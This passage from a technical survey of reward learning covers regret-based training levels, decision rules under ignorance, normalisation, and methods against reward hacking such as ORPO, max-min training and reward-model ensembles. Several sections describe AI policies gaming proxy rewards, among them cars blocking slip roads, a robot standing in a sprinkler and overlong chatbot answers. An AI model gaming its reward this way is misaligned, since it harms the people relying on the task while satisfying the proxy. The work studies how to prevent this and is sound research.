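With random sampling, the mouse pursued the wrong goal in the corner and key tasks when fewer than about 10 per cent of training levels were distinguishing. In the dish task, 1 per cent was enough to prevent this. All the regret-based methods succeeded in the corner task at 1 per cent, and some did so at much lower shares. The best method, which also made small edits to stored levels and calculated the highest possible return exactly, performed well in all three tasks at every share above zero. In the dish task, 1.5 billion steps of random sampling did less to prevent the mouse from pursuing the wrong goal than 200 million steps of most regret-based methods.

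In real tasks, the highest possible return on a level can rarely be calculated exactly. The practical alternative was to use the highest return the mouse had achieved on that level. In the key task, this made the level-editing method do worse than random sampling. The mouse rarely achieved a high return by luck on levels with few chests, so the method underestimated its regret there and neglected the levels most needed in training. The opponent also has to be able to reach the right levels. When training contained no distinguishing levels, the level-editing method succeeded only if its edits could create them.

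In an appendix, Abdel Sadek and colleagues replace regret with worst-case value, so that the opponent looks for levels where the mouse's return is lowest. In some levels, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, so every policy earns nothing. In most runs of the corner task, these impossible levels filled about 80 per cent of the opponent's store, compared with about 18 per cent of the ordinary levels it drew from. The mouse had nothing to learn from them and ended up performing badly even with the cheese in its usual corner. An impossible level has zero regret, because no policy could have done better there, so an opponent that measures regret accurately has no reason to keep it.

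## The five rules compared on one problem and by their invariances

The table below scores all five rules in the robot's new yard. The average cost weights every reward in the rectangle equally. The worst cost and the largest regret are each the highest value that any reward in the rectangle gives.

| Rule | What the robot does | Average cost | Worst cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | road, then mud | 12 | 17 | 10 |
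| Maximum entropy | grass, then mud | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Centroid | grass, then road | 10 | 13 | 6 |
| Worst-case value | road, then road | 11 | 11 | 8 |
| Minimax regret | grass on 2/3 of trips, mud on 40% | 10.73 | 14.73 | 3.73 |

The maximum-entropy row is for a robot that takes the best route for its fitted reward. The minimax-regret figures are averages over coin tosses, and a robot that had to commit to one route would get the figures in the centroid row.

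By definition, each of the last three rules does best in the column it optimises, so none of them beats another in every column. Maximum margin does worse than all three in every column. Maximum entropy does no better than any of them in any column, though it ties with worst-case planning on average cost and largest regret.

The comparison puts the first two rules at a disadvantage because they optimise fit to the operator's behaviour in the training yard. Both succeed there, since a planner with either reward takes the detour. They do poorly in the new yard largely because the bounds on mud are wide. If the engineer had known that a mud cell costs at most 4, driving through mud would have been right under every reward. The maximum-entropy route would then have had the lowest average cost and, among fixed routes, the smallest maximum regret. Even with the wide bounds, the maximum-margin route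 is best in 13 per cent of the rectangle and the maximum-entropy route in 27 per cent.

### Changes that should make no difference

Another way to compare the rules is to redescribe a problem without changing anything that the expert's behaviour could reveal, and check whether the choice stays the same. Suppose two rewards fit the data, and the agent has two options in the new environment:

| Option | Value under $r_1$ | Value under $r_2$ |
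|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 2 |

With equal weights, B has the higher average (3 against 2.5). It also has the higher worst value (2 against 0) and the smaller largest regret (1 against 2). All three deployment rules therefore pick B, if the agent has to commit to one option. Four changes to the problem give different results:

| Change | Average | Worst-case value | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
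| none | B | B | B |
| add 10 to $r_2$ | B | **A** | B |
| multiply $r_2$ by 0.1 | **A** | B | **A** |
| add option C, worth 9 under $r_1$ and $-10$ under $r_2$ | B | B | **A** |
| list $r_1$ three times | **A** | B | B |

Adding 10 to $r_2$ makes $r_1$ the worst case for both options, so maximin chooses A, which is better under $r_1$. In an endless task with $\gamma = 0.9$, raising the reward by 1 at every step adds this 10, because the extra rewards sum to $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. Potential shaping with $\Phi = -10$ at the start also adds 10. Neither change affects what an expert does, so the maximin choice depends on a constant that we cannot infer from demonstrations.

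Multiplying $r_2$ by a factor $k$ makes the loss from choosing A under $r_2$ equal to $2k$, while the loss from choosing B under $r_1$ stays at 1. Both the average and minimax regret compare these two losses, so both switch to A once $k$ falls below 0.5. The demonstrations don't determine $k$, because behaviour doesn't reveal a reward's scale. For the average, shrinking a reward tenfold has the same effect as cutting its prior odds tenfold, so even a carefully chosen prior doesn't fix the rewards' weights unless their scales are chosen too.

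Maximin keeps B in this test only because of where the zero of $r_2$ is. Adding 10 to $r_2$ makes maximin choose A. Multiplying the shifted reward by 0.1 then gives 1 for A and 1.2 for B, and maximin switches back to B. Applying the same shift or the same multiplier to both rewards changes none of the choices.

The robot avoids these problems because every reward in its rectangle sets the penalty for a road cell at exactly 1. But the engineer could equally have measured everything in grass cells, by dividing each reward by its own $g$, which leaves the operator's preferences unchanged. Staying on the road then has a penalty of $11/g$, which is 3.67 grass cells if $g = 3$. Taking the grass and then the road has a penalty of $1 + 4/g$, which is at most 2.33. Worst-case planning now sends the robot across the grass. Minimax regret sends it across the grass on every trip instead of two thirds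 of them, and still sends it through the mud on 40 per cent. The average, with the same weights on the rewards, still picks grass and then road. To justify road cells as the unit, the engineer needs a reason from outside the demonstrations, such as a known amount of battery charge per road cell.

Option C affects minimax regret because it raises the best possible value under $r_1$ to 9. The regrets under $r_1$ become 4 for A and 5 for B, both larger than A's regret of 2 under $r_2$. An agent that can randomise changes its behaviour just as sharply. It picks B with probability 2/3 and A with probability 1/3 when C is unavailable, but A with probability 6/7 and C with probability 1/7 when C is available. For a learned reward, the choice between two plans can therefore depend on whether the planner's model allows some third plan, even a reckless one.

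Listing $r_1$ three times raises its share of the average from a half to three quarters. Repeated training runs can easily produce a list with such near-duplicates. In a continuous set, the engineer's choice of scale has a similar effect. Suppose the penalty for mud grows with the square of its depth. Spreading belief evenly over depth instead of penalty lowers the average $m$ from 5 to 3.33, and the robot drives into the mud. The other two deployment rules use only the ends of the range, so their choices don't change.

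The maximum-margin and maximum-entropy methods each choose one reward before deployment. Planning with a single reward passes every test here, because shifting or rescaling that reward, or adding an option, cannot reverse the order of A and B. The methods are, however, sensitive to how the training yard is described, as the examples of the ignored muddy short cut and the duplicate detour showed.

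### Milnor's axioms

Statisticians and economists studied these rules as ways to choose under ignorance, where someone knows the possible states of the world but has no probabilities for them. In reward learning, the unknown state of the world is the true reward. The equal-weights rule is named after Pierre-Simon Laplace. Abraham Wald proposed maximin in 1950, and Savage described minimax regret in 1951. Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951, published more widely in 1954) compared such rules by the axioms they satisfy.

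Three of the tests above correspond to axioms. Under column linearity, adding a constant to every payoff in one state changes nothing. Under row adjunction, adding a new option doesn't change the order of the old ones. Under column duplication, listing a state twice makes no difference. Of these, maximin breaks column linearity, minimax regret breaks row adjunction, and the average breaks column duplication.

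All three rules satisfy the remaining relevant axioms. They rank the options completely and transitively, ignore the labels of options and states, and prefer an option that is better in every state. Their rankings are also continuous in the payoffs, so a preference that holds throughout a converging sequence of problems also holds in the limit. Mixing two equally good options by a coin toss never produces a worse option.

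Minimax regret does satisfy a weaker form of row adjunction, which *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) states. The weaker axiom requires only that adding an option that is never the sole best in any state leave the ranking unchanged. Option C is the sole best under $r_1$, so the axiom allows adding C to change the ranking.

Why can no rule keep everything? Write each option as a list of its values under the possible rewards, and suppose a rule satisfies all the axioms. It must treat $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ as equally good, since they differ only in labels. Listing the second reward twice shows that $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,1)$ are equally good too. Subtracting 1 from every value under the first reward gives

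$$(0,0,0) \sim (-1,1,1),$$

where $\sim$ means "equally good". So losing 1 under one reward and gaining 1 under the other two is a neutral trade. The labels don't matter, so it is neutral whichever reward takes the loss, and column linearity makes it neutral from any starting point. Now make the trade three times, with a different reward taking the loss each time:

$$(0,0,0) \sim (-1,1,1) \sim (0,0,2) \sim (1,1,1).$$

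Row adjunction lets us put all four options in one list, so by transitivity the first and last are equally good. But the last is better under every reward, which is a contradiction.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, proves that giving up column linearity and keeping the other conditions also fails if the rule must prefer an option that is never worse and sometimes better. Again $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$ are equally good, and splitting the second state makes $(2,1,1)$ and $(1,2,2)$ equally good. Swapping the first and third states makes $(1,2,2)$ and $(2,2,1)$ equally good. So $(2,1,1)$ is as good as $(2,2,1)$, although $(2,2,1)$ is never worse and sometimes better. Gustafsson concludes that the usual objection to the Laplace rule, its sensitivity to how one divides up the states, applies to every plausible rule.

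Maximin gives up that stronger dominance condition. Puppe and Schlag describe a firm that can make a product for 1 and sell it to a single customer who will pay up to 4, without knowing what a rival will charge. Prices of 1, 2, 3 and 4 all guarantee a profit of at least zero, so maximin ranks them equally, even though a price of 2 never earns less than a price of 1 and sometimes earns more. Minimax regret picks 3. (Gustafsson notes that minimax regret breaks the stronger condition too, in other problems.)

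Milnor's framework also assumes that one utility function measures the payoffs in every state, so 5 in one state is as good as 5 in another. Nothing guarantees this when the unknown state is the reward itself. Puppe and Schlag show how much the axioms rely on such comparisons. Suppose the only possible payoffs are 0 and 1 in bad states and 10, 20 and 25 in good ones. A rule that ignores the bad states whenever there are good ones, and maximises the lowest payoff in the good ones, then satisfies all the axioms that normally single out maximin. The axiom about labels does not constrain the rule here, because no good-state payoff ever equals a bad-state one. Puppe and Schlag restore the usual results by requiring the ranges of payoffs to overlap. For learned rewards, shifting a reward's zero point can create or remove an overlap.

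Suppose the zero and scale of each reward are pure convention. We can then subtract 4 from $r_1$ and halve $r_2$, which gives A the values $(1, 0)$ and B the values $(0, 1)$. A rule that ignores labels has to call this a tie. The same argument works for any two options that two rewards rank in opposite orders, so choosing between such options requires a judgement about how much a unit of one reward is worth in units of the other.

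A common way to avoid that judgement is to rescale every reward so that its worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1. With only A and B available, this produces the tie just described. With option C included, A scores $(0.2, 0.83)$, B scores $(0, 1)$ and C scores $(1, 0)$, and all three deployment rules choose A. After rescaling, the three rules' choices no longer depend on the rewards' arbitrary zeros and units, but they do depend on which options are available.

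### Three centres of the feasible set

The rules also differ in where they place a single reward within the set. Each alternative to the expert's behaviour gives a constraint $R \cdot d_i \ge 0$, where $d_i$ is the difference between the two occupancy measures. If one rescales every $d_i$ to length 1, then $R \cdot d_i$ is the distance from $R$ to the boundary of that constraint. Maximising the smallest margin now means getting as far as possible from the nearest boundary:

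$$\max_{\lVert R \rVert = 1} \ \min_i \ R \cdot d_i.$$

In a bounded set with flat sides, the point whose nearest side is farthest away is the centre of the largest ball that fits inside. The centroid is the set's centre of mass. If the error is straight-line distance, Lazzati and Metelli's error-minimising reward is the centre of the smallest ball that contains the set.

Suppose the robot's operator later drives over 5 grass cells and 3 mud cells to avoid a road detour of 45 cells. That choice implies $5g + 3m \le 45$, which cuts the rectangle along a diagonal and leaves a triangle with corners at $(3,0)$, $(9,0)$ and $(3,10)$.

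| Centre | $g$ | $m$ | Route in the new yard |
|---|---|---|---|
| of the largest ball inside | 5.17 | 2.17 | grass, then mud |
| of mass | 5 | 3.33 | grass, then mud |
| of the smallest ball outside | 6 | 5 | grass, then road |

In the original rectangle, the last two centres coincide at $(6, 5)$. The largest ball inside has a radius of 3, and its centre can be anywhere from $m = 3$ to $m = 7$, so it doesn't determine whether the robot enters the mud. Ng and Russell's programme reached $g = 9$ because it moved away from only one side, $g = 3$.

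The centre of mass has the advantage that it doesn't depend on the units for each terrain, whereas the centre of a ball does. If the engineer divided each mud cell into five pieces, each with a fifth of the penalty, the largest ball inside the triangle would have its centre at a penalty of 4.19 for a whole mud cell, and the robot would go round the mud. Classification offers the same choice of centres. A support vector machine uses the centre of the largest ball within the set of classifiers that fit the data, while the Bayes point machine uses an estimate of the centre of mass to approximate a vote among all of those classifiers.

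The strongest case for the outer ball comes from inverse optimisation, which infers the costs an agent is minimising from its decisions. Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel (2021), in *Contextual Inverse Optimization*, let an opponent choose both the true costs, from all those that fit, and the next decision problem. Only the direction of a cost vector affects decisions, so they measure distance by angle and scale the problem so that regret cannot exceed 1. If the chosen costs lie at an angle $\theta$ from the true ones, the largest regret is

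$$\sin\theta \ \text{ for } \theta < 90^\circ, \qquad 1 \ \text{ otherwise}.$$

The sine appears because, in the worst problem, two options are equally good under the chosen costs. Their difference is then at right angles to the chosen cost vector, and $\sin\theta$ is the largest fraction of the true cost vector's length that can lie in such a direction.

The best choice is therefore the circumcentre, the axis of the narrowest circular cone that contains every cost vector that fits. If all these vectors lie within 30 degrees of the axis, regret is at most 0.5. For each angle, there are data sets for which no policy can guarantee lower regret. This is a good reason to use a geometric centre when the next environment could be anything. But the robot's engineer already has the map of the new yard, where only the thresholds at $g = 7$ and $m = 4$ matter.

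The circumcentre can lie on the edge of the set, as it does in the triangle. Besbes and colleagues show that when a learner recomputes the circumcentre after every decision, its total regret can grow in proportion to the number of decisions. The opponent keeps offering choices where the circumcentre is only just on the wrong side, so the learner loses each time while the expert's corrections remove very little of the set. Total regret grows only logarithmically if the learner instead surrounds the set with a cone of elliptical cross-section and uses the cone's axis.

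*Learning in Inverse Optimization* (Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2023) argues for the incentre, the direction farthest from the boundary of the set of cost vectors that fit the data. The incentre tolerates the largest disturbance to the data, whereas the circumcentre guards against the worst case for the true cost vector. A convex programme finds the incentre when the expert has finitely many options. For the circumcentre, even finding the cost vector farthest from a candidate is NP-hard. If no cost vector fits all the data, the circumcentre is undefined, but slack variables extend the incentre to that case. With a particular loss and features, this extension is maximum margin planning.

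Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues compared seven methods on simulated decisions about which of six items to take, using up to 100 training examples and ten random true cost vectors. The incentre and the elliptical versions of both centres did about equally well on new decisions and clearly beat the plain circumcentre. Computing all the results took 98 seconds for the incentre, 1,323 for the circumcentre, and 915 and 1,345 for the elliptical versions. They suggest that the better methods do well because they stay away from the edge of the set.

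That experiment measured average performance on decisions drawn from the same distribution as the training data, so it did not test the guarantee for which the circumcentre is optimal. It also left out the centre of mass, which a uniform draw of true costs would probably have favoured.

### When a normalisation changes the prediction

Economists often set a payoff to zero when the data don't determine it, and this can change what a model predicts. Suppose a firm earns 2 a year while it is in a market, pays 15 to enter, and can sell its equipment for 10 when it leaves. With $\gamma = 0.9$, entering and staying forever is worth $20 - 15 = 5$. An economist who sees only when firms enter and leave cannot recover all three numbers, and may set the resale value to zero. The estimated profit is then 1 a year and the estimated entry cost is 5. With these figures, entering and staying is still worth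 $10 - 5 = 5$, and the model reproduces every decision the firm makes, because the figures differ from the true ones only by potential shaping.

The normalised figures predict the effects of some policies correctly:

| Policy | True figures | Normalised figures |
|---|---|---|
| entry cost rises by 3 | entry is worth 2, firm enters | entry is worth 2, firm enters |
| entry cost rises by half | entry is worth $-2.5$, firm stays out | entry is worth 2.5, firm enters |
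| each year, half the firms that stay lose their licence without compensation | firm in the market sells up | firm in the market stays |

A fixed fee adds the same amount to both versions. A percentage increase adds less in the normalised version, because the normalisation cut the entry cost from 15 to 5. The licence rule changes the transition probabilities, so the shaping no longer cancels. A firm that could sell its equipment for 10 would rather sell than risk losing it, but in the normalised version it has nothing to sell.

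*Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) works out which predictions of this kind the data can determine even though they leave the payoffs undetermined. Its framework also covers changes to payoffs other than simple additions, and changes to the set of available choices. According to the survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), when several firms respond to one another, even the effect of adding a known amount to payoffs can be undetermined. The addition changes rivals' behaviour, which affects each firm much as a change in transition probabilities would.

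According to the general test in Gao (2026), *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, data can settle a prediction only if all the sets of unknowns that the model treats as equivalent give the same prediction. This closely resembles Skalse and colleagues' condition for harmless ambiguity. Choice probabilities usually pass the test, while levels of welfare and percentage changes in welfare usually fail. Gao compares such percentages to a rise in temperature from 1°C to 11°C, which is an increase of 1,000 per cent in Celsius, 53 per cent in Fahrenheit and 3.6 per cent in kelvins.

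Changes in welfare measured in money can pass Gao's test. In a standard model of consumer choice, subtracting removes the arbitrary zero, and dividing by the weight consumers give to price removes the arbitrary scale. Measuring the robot's regret in road cells also removes the arbitrary scale, but the choice of unit can still change the robot's route, as the switch to grass cells showed.

No normalisation suits every purpose, so one can choose it for the prediction at hand. *Choosing What to Calibrate and What to Estimate in Structural Models* (2026) addresses which parameters an economist should fix in advance and which to estimate for a given prediction, so that small errors in the fixed ones do the least harm. Lazzati and Metelli use similar reasoning to choose a separate reward for each use, but they guard against every reward in the feasible set, not only small errors.

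## How strong optimisation exploits the chosen reward

A selection rule's arbitrary choices do the most damage when a planner searches hard for the policy with the highest score. If a planner returns the policy $\pi_{\hat R}$ for the chosen reward $\hat R$, the exploitability of $\hat R$ is

$$\text{Expl}(\hat R) = \max_{R \in \mathcal{F}} \Big[\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) - J_R(\pi_{\hat R})\Big].$$

The robot's exploitability figures of 10 for maximum margin, 8 for maximum entropy and 6 for the centroid are small only because the yard has so few routes. Suppose the yard had a fifth route that crossed it through 20 mud cells. The maximum margin and maximum entropy rewards give mud no penalty, so the new route would have a total penalty of zero and the planner would take it. If the true penalties are 3 for grass and 10 for mud, that route's true penalty is 200, when another route's would have been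 7, and the exploitability of both rewards rises to 193. The centroid's rises only to 13, because its penalty of 5 per mud cell keeps the planner off the new route.

The demonstrations constrain the reward only where the operator drove or could have driven. A planner searches everywhere else too and picks the route with the highest score, so the more routes it can consider, the more likely it is to find one whose score is high by mistake. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of training language models on people's judgements, likewise says that a reward model can fit the observed preferences well and still give no guarantee once a policy optimises it. Typical symptoms are repetitive or overlong answers that the reward model scores highly but people dislike.

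### Rewards that agree where the reference policy goes

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this into a definition. Take a reference policy $\pi_0$, such as typical human behaviour, and let $\mu_\pi$ be a policy's occupancy measure scaled to sum to 1. Shift and rescale the proxy reward $P$ and the true reward $R$ so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 over the state-action pairs that $\pi_0$ visits. The proxy is $r$-correlated with the true reward if

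$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_0}[P R] = r > 0.$$

Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than $\pi_0$ does. This condition is deliberately weak. An earlier definition required a proxy that no optimisation could hack, and only rescaled copies of the true reward met that requirement.

One of their test cases is a motorway simulation in which the policy controls a few autonomous cars among human drivers. The true reward is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary traffic, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But when a policy optimises average speed, the autonomous cars block the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway moves freely while the drivers stuck behind them never reach their destinations.

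Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true improvement:

$$J_R(\pi) - J_R(\pi_0) \ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[P] - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big), \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_0(s,a)} - 1.$$

The quantity $\chi^2$ measures how much the policy's visits differ from those of the reference policy $\pi_0$. It is zero if they are identical and infinite if the policy goes anywhere $\pi_0$ never goes. Occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO) maximises the proxy reward minus a multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. If a robot's reference policy never enters mud, the penalty for entering it is infinite, whatever reward the proxy assigns to mud.

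Developers of language models already penalise departures from a reference model, usually by comparing action probabilities. This can fail over many steps. In a simulation of insulin dosing, for example, the proxy rewards spending less on insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step has nearly the same action probabilities as the reference policy, yet the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can give a lower bound like theirs. For a chatbot that answers single prompts, the whole answer counts as one action, so the two kinds of penalty coincide. The usual measure, Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, also grows slowly when a policy does something that was very rare under the reference policy, whereas $\chi^2$ grows very fast.

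They tested the idea in five environments, and each cell below gives the true reward:

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | $\chi^2$ penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
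| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

The pandemic policy sets lockdown rules, and its proxy leaves out their political downsides. In the tomato grid, a robot waters plants, and the proxy gives it extra reward for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant looks watered. For the language model, a large reward model serves as the true reward and a small one as the proxy.

Without a penalty, reward hacking occurred every time. The other columns make the penalties look somewhat better than they would be in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a designer who doesn't know the true reward could not have picked.

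### Training against the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, apply the maximin rule to the set of rewards that have correlation $r$ with the proxy. They look for the policy whose value under the worst reward in that set is highest. The worst reward cannot be chosen separately for each state, as it can in robust planning with rectangular uncertainty sets, because the correlation depends on the rewards in all states.

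The opponent's problem has an exact solution. Let $L = \mu_\pi / \mu_0$ be the ratio of the policy's visits to the reference policy's, so that $\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[R] = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_0}[L R]$. Every permitted reward splits into two parts,

$$R = rP + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;U,$$

where $U$ has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the proxy. The correlation fixes the first part and leaves the opponent free to choose $U$. The visit ratio splits in the same way:

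$$L = 1 + \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[P]\,P + D, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\mu_0}[D^2] = \chi^2 - \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[P]^2.$$

Here $D$ is the part of the policy's change in behaviour that the proxy does not account for. Multiplying the two expressions and averaging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[R] = r\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[P] + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu_0}[D\,U].$$

The opponent makes the last term as negative as possible by pointing $U$ directly against $D$. The worst reward is therefore

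$$R^* = rP - \sqrt{1-r^2}\;\frac{D}{\sqrt{\chi^2 - \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[P]^2}},$$

which takes reward away wherever the policy goes more often than the proxy alone would explain. (Liu and colleagues get there with Lagrange multipliers and use a similar split to prove that the solution is a global minimum.) Substituting it gives the training objective, which is also a lower bound on the true improvement, measured in standard deviations of the true reward:

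$$J_R(\pi) - J_R(\pi_0) \ \ge\ r\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[P] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[P]^2}.$$

The bound requires coverage, meaning that the policy visits only state-action pairs that the reference policy also visits. The correlation does not constrain the reward for any other pair, so the opponent could make that reward arbitrarily low.

Suppose the reference policy picks each of three actions a third of the time, and the standardised proxy gives them 1.22, 0 and −1.22. For a policy that always picks the first action, $\chi^2 = 2$ and the max-min bound guarantees an improvement of $1.22r - 0.71\sqrt{1-r^2}$. At $r = 0.9$ this is 0.79, while Laidlaw and colleagues' bound gives 0.68. Both bounds reach zero at $r = 0.5$. More generally, for any policy that improves the proxy, each bound is positive exactly when $\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[P] > \sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. The max-min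 bound is tighter and ranks policies differently, but it doesn't guarantee improvement for any policy where the older bound fails to.

Both methods have to estimate $L$ in large environments, and both use a classifier meant to tell the two policies' visits apart. Liu and colleagues found that the original ORPO code barely trained this classifier. In the traffic task, its loss stayed near 1.4, which is what guessing would give. Longer training brought the loss below 0.2.

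They then compared the methods in the same five environments. The worst-case columns are in standard deviations and exclude pairs that the reference policy appears never to visit.

| Environment | $r$ | True reward: reference | True reward: ORPO | True reward: max-min | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
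| Pandemic | 0.7 | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose (true reward in thousands) | 0.9 | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato grid | 0.4 | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 0.4 | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

Max-min training has the better worst case in every row, as expected, since that is what it optimises. In the tomato grid, ORPO with a well-trained classifier did better still, at −1.09. On true reward, max-min beats ORPO in two environments and loses in three. For the language model, Liu and colleagues also trained a policy on the average score of five reward models. It reached 16.12, barely above the reference model. But the five reward models all started from the same small pretrained model, and averaging is the least cautious way to combine them.

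A policy that copies the reference policy has a worst-case value of zero, and every trained policy in the table scores below that in the worst-case columns. Training therefore failed to find the best policy by its own criterion. The experiment shows gains in true reward, but the theorem did not guarantee an improvement in any of the five environments.

A second version does better on this count by allowing only rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Liu and colleagues tried it in two environments, and its guaranteed improvement was positive in both, at 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic. It also had the highest true reward of any method in the pandemic task, −9.90. But when they repeated the worst-case test with the true reward's features, some of which the proxy lacked, the guaranteed improvements fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

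The correlation $r$ is the hardest input to supply. Liu and colleagues trained max-min policies at nine values of $r$ in each of four environments. In 23 of the 36 cases, the policy earned less true reward than the reference policy, which the method is meant to prevent. The policies avoided this only at $r = 0.3$ and $r = 0.4$ in the traffic task, and only at values of 0.7 and above in the glucose task.

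Liu and colleagues choose $r$ by training a policy at each setting and keeping the one with the best worst-case value. This needs no access to the true reward, and it picked reasonable settings in their experiments, though in the glucose task it chose 0.9, which earned −48.2, when 0.8 would have earned −33.3. The method is hard to justify in general, because each $r$ defines a different set of rewards to test against. A policy can look safer at a high $r$ merely because that set contains fewer hostile rewards. They suggest either estimating $r$ by obtaining true rewards for a sample of the reference policy's visits, or minimising the largest regret over all values of $r$.

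### The geometry of Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain this with the polytope of achievable occupancy measures. The proxy and the true reward are two directions in the same space. If they are less than 90 degrees apart, moving a policy in the interior of the polytope straight in the proxy's direction also raises its true value. When the policy reaches a face, it has to move along the face instead, which still raises the proxy value but may lower the true value.

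The robot's new yard is a two-dimensional example of this, with the probability $p$ of crossing the grass and the probability $q$ of crossing the mud replacing the full occupancy measure. The possible policies fill a square. Under penalties $(g, m)$, value rises fastest in the direction $(7-g,\ 4-m)$. Suppose the engineer optimises the reward with penalties at the centre of mass of the triangle in the previous section, $(5, 3.33)$, and the true penalties are $(3, 6)$. The two directions are then $(2, 0.67)$ and $(4, -2)$, which are 45 degrees apart.

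| Stage of training | $p$ | $q$ | Expected cost under the proxy | True expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 9.67 | 10 |
| reaches the edge of the square | 1 | 0.67 | 8.56 | 8.33 |
| fully optimised | 1 | 1 | 8.33 | 9 |

At the edge, the robot already crosses the grass on every trip. It can improve its proxy score further only by driving through the mud more often, which is a mistake under the true penalties.

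Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping in time. Suppose the true reward lies within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy. A step at an angle $\varphi$ to the proxy's direction improves the proxy in proportion to $\cos\varphi$. It lowers the value under some permitted reward exactly when $\varphi + \theta$ exceeds 90 degrees, or equivalently when

$$\cos\varphi < \sin\theta.$$

So training should stop once the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance drops below $\sin\theta$ times its maximum. For the robot, $\sin 45^\circ$ is 0.71 and the gain falls from 1 to 0.32 at the edge, so the rule stops the robot at the lowest true cost it would reach. If the gain per unit of distance only shrinks during training, the policy at the stopping point has the highest worst-case value of any policy along the way. The drawback is that the robot also stops when the proxy is right, and then loses 0.22.

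To see how common the effect is, they generated random pairs of rewards in grid worlds, random MDPs and tree-shaped environments. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. They supplied the true angle in these tests, and the guarantee does not hold if an engineer's bound on the angle is too small.

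Karwowski and colleagues' other method ignores the training path and searches all policies for the one with the best worst case. It rewards movement in the proxy's direction and subtracts $\tan\theta$ times the movement in every other direction. Liu and colleagues' objective has the same form, since a correlation is the cosine of an angle, and dividing their formula by $r = \cos\theta$ produces the same factor of $\tan\theta$. But Karwowski and colleagues count all state-action pairs equally when measuring the angle, while a correlation weights each pair by how often the reference policy visits it. Mud is therefore infinitely risky under Liu and colleagues' objective, but only one direction among many under Karwowski and colleagues' method.

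### Scoring with several reward models

Developers of language models rarely have a usable description of the feasible set. A common substitute is to train several reward models and treat their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. The standard ways to combine the scores are to take the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. If three models score one answer 5, 5 and 5 and another 9, 9 and 0, the second answer has the higher mean (6 against 5), but the first has the higher minimum (5 against 0). The first also scores higher on the mean minus a tenth of the variance (5 against 4.2).

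*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives all three from one pessimistic formula. For scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$,

$$\tilde r = -\alpha \log\Big(\frac1k \sum_{i=1}^k e^{-r_i/\alpha}\Big) \ \approx\ \bar r - \frac{\text{Var}(r)}{2\alpha}.$$

A very large $\alpha$ gives the mean, an $\alpha$ near zero gives the minimum, and cutting off the series after its second term gives the variance penalty. Choosing between them therefore means choosing how much pessimism to apply, and all three can detect errors only where the models disagree.

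In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste and colleagues compared a single reward model with three ways of combining an ensemble's scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a variance penalty. They treated a larger model's scores as the true reward. In best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score, true reward did not fall under the minimum or the variance penalty, even with 12,500 answers per prompt. It did fall under the mean when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation, but removing it also required a small KL penalty.

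Eisenstein and colleagues reached a more guarded conclusion the same year. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) recounts their finding that even an ensemble of separately pretrained members did not eliminate reward hacking, because all its members shared some failures.

A simple model shows why. Let member $i$ give the score

$$r_i = R + b + e_i,$$

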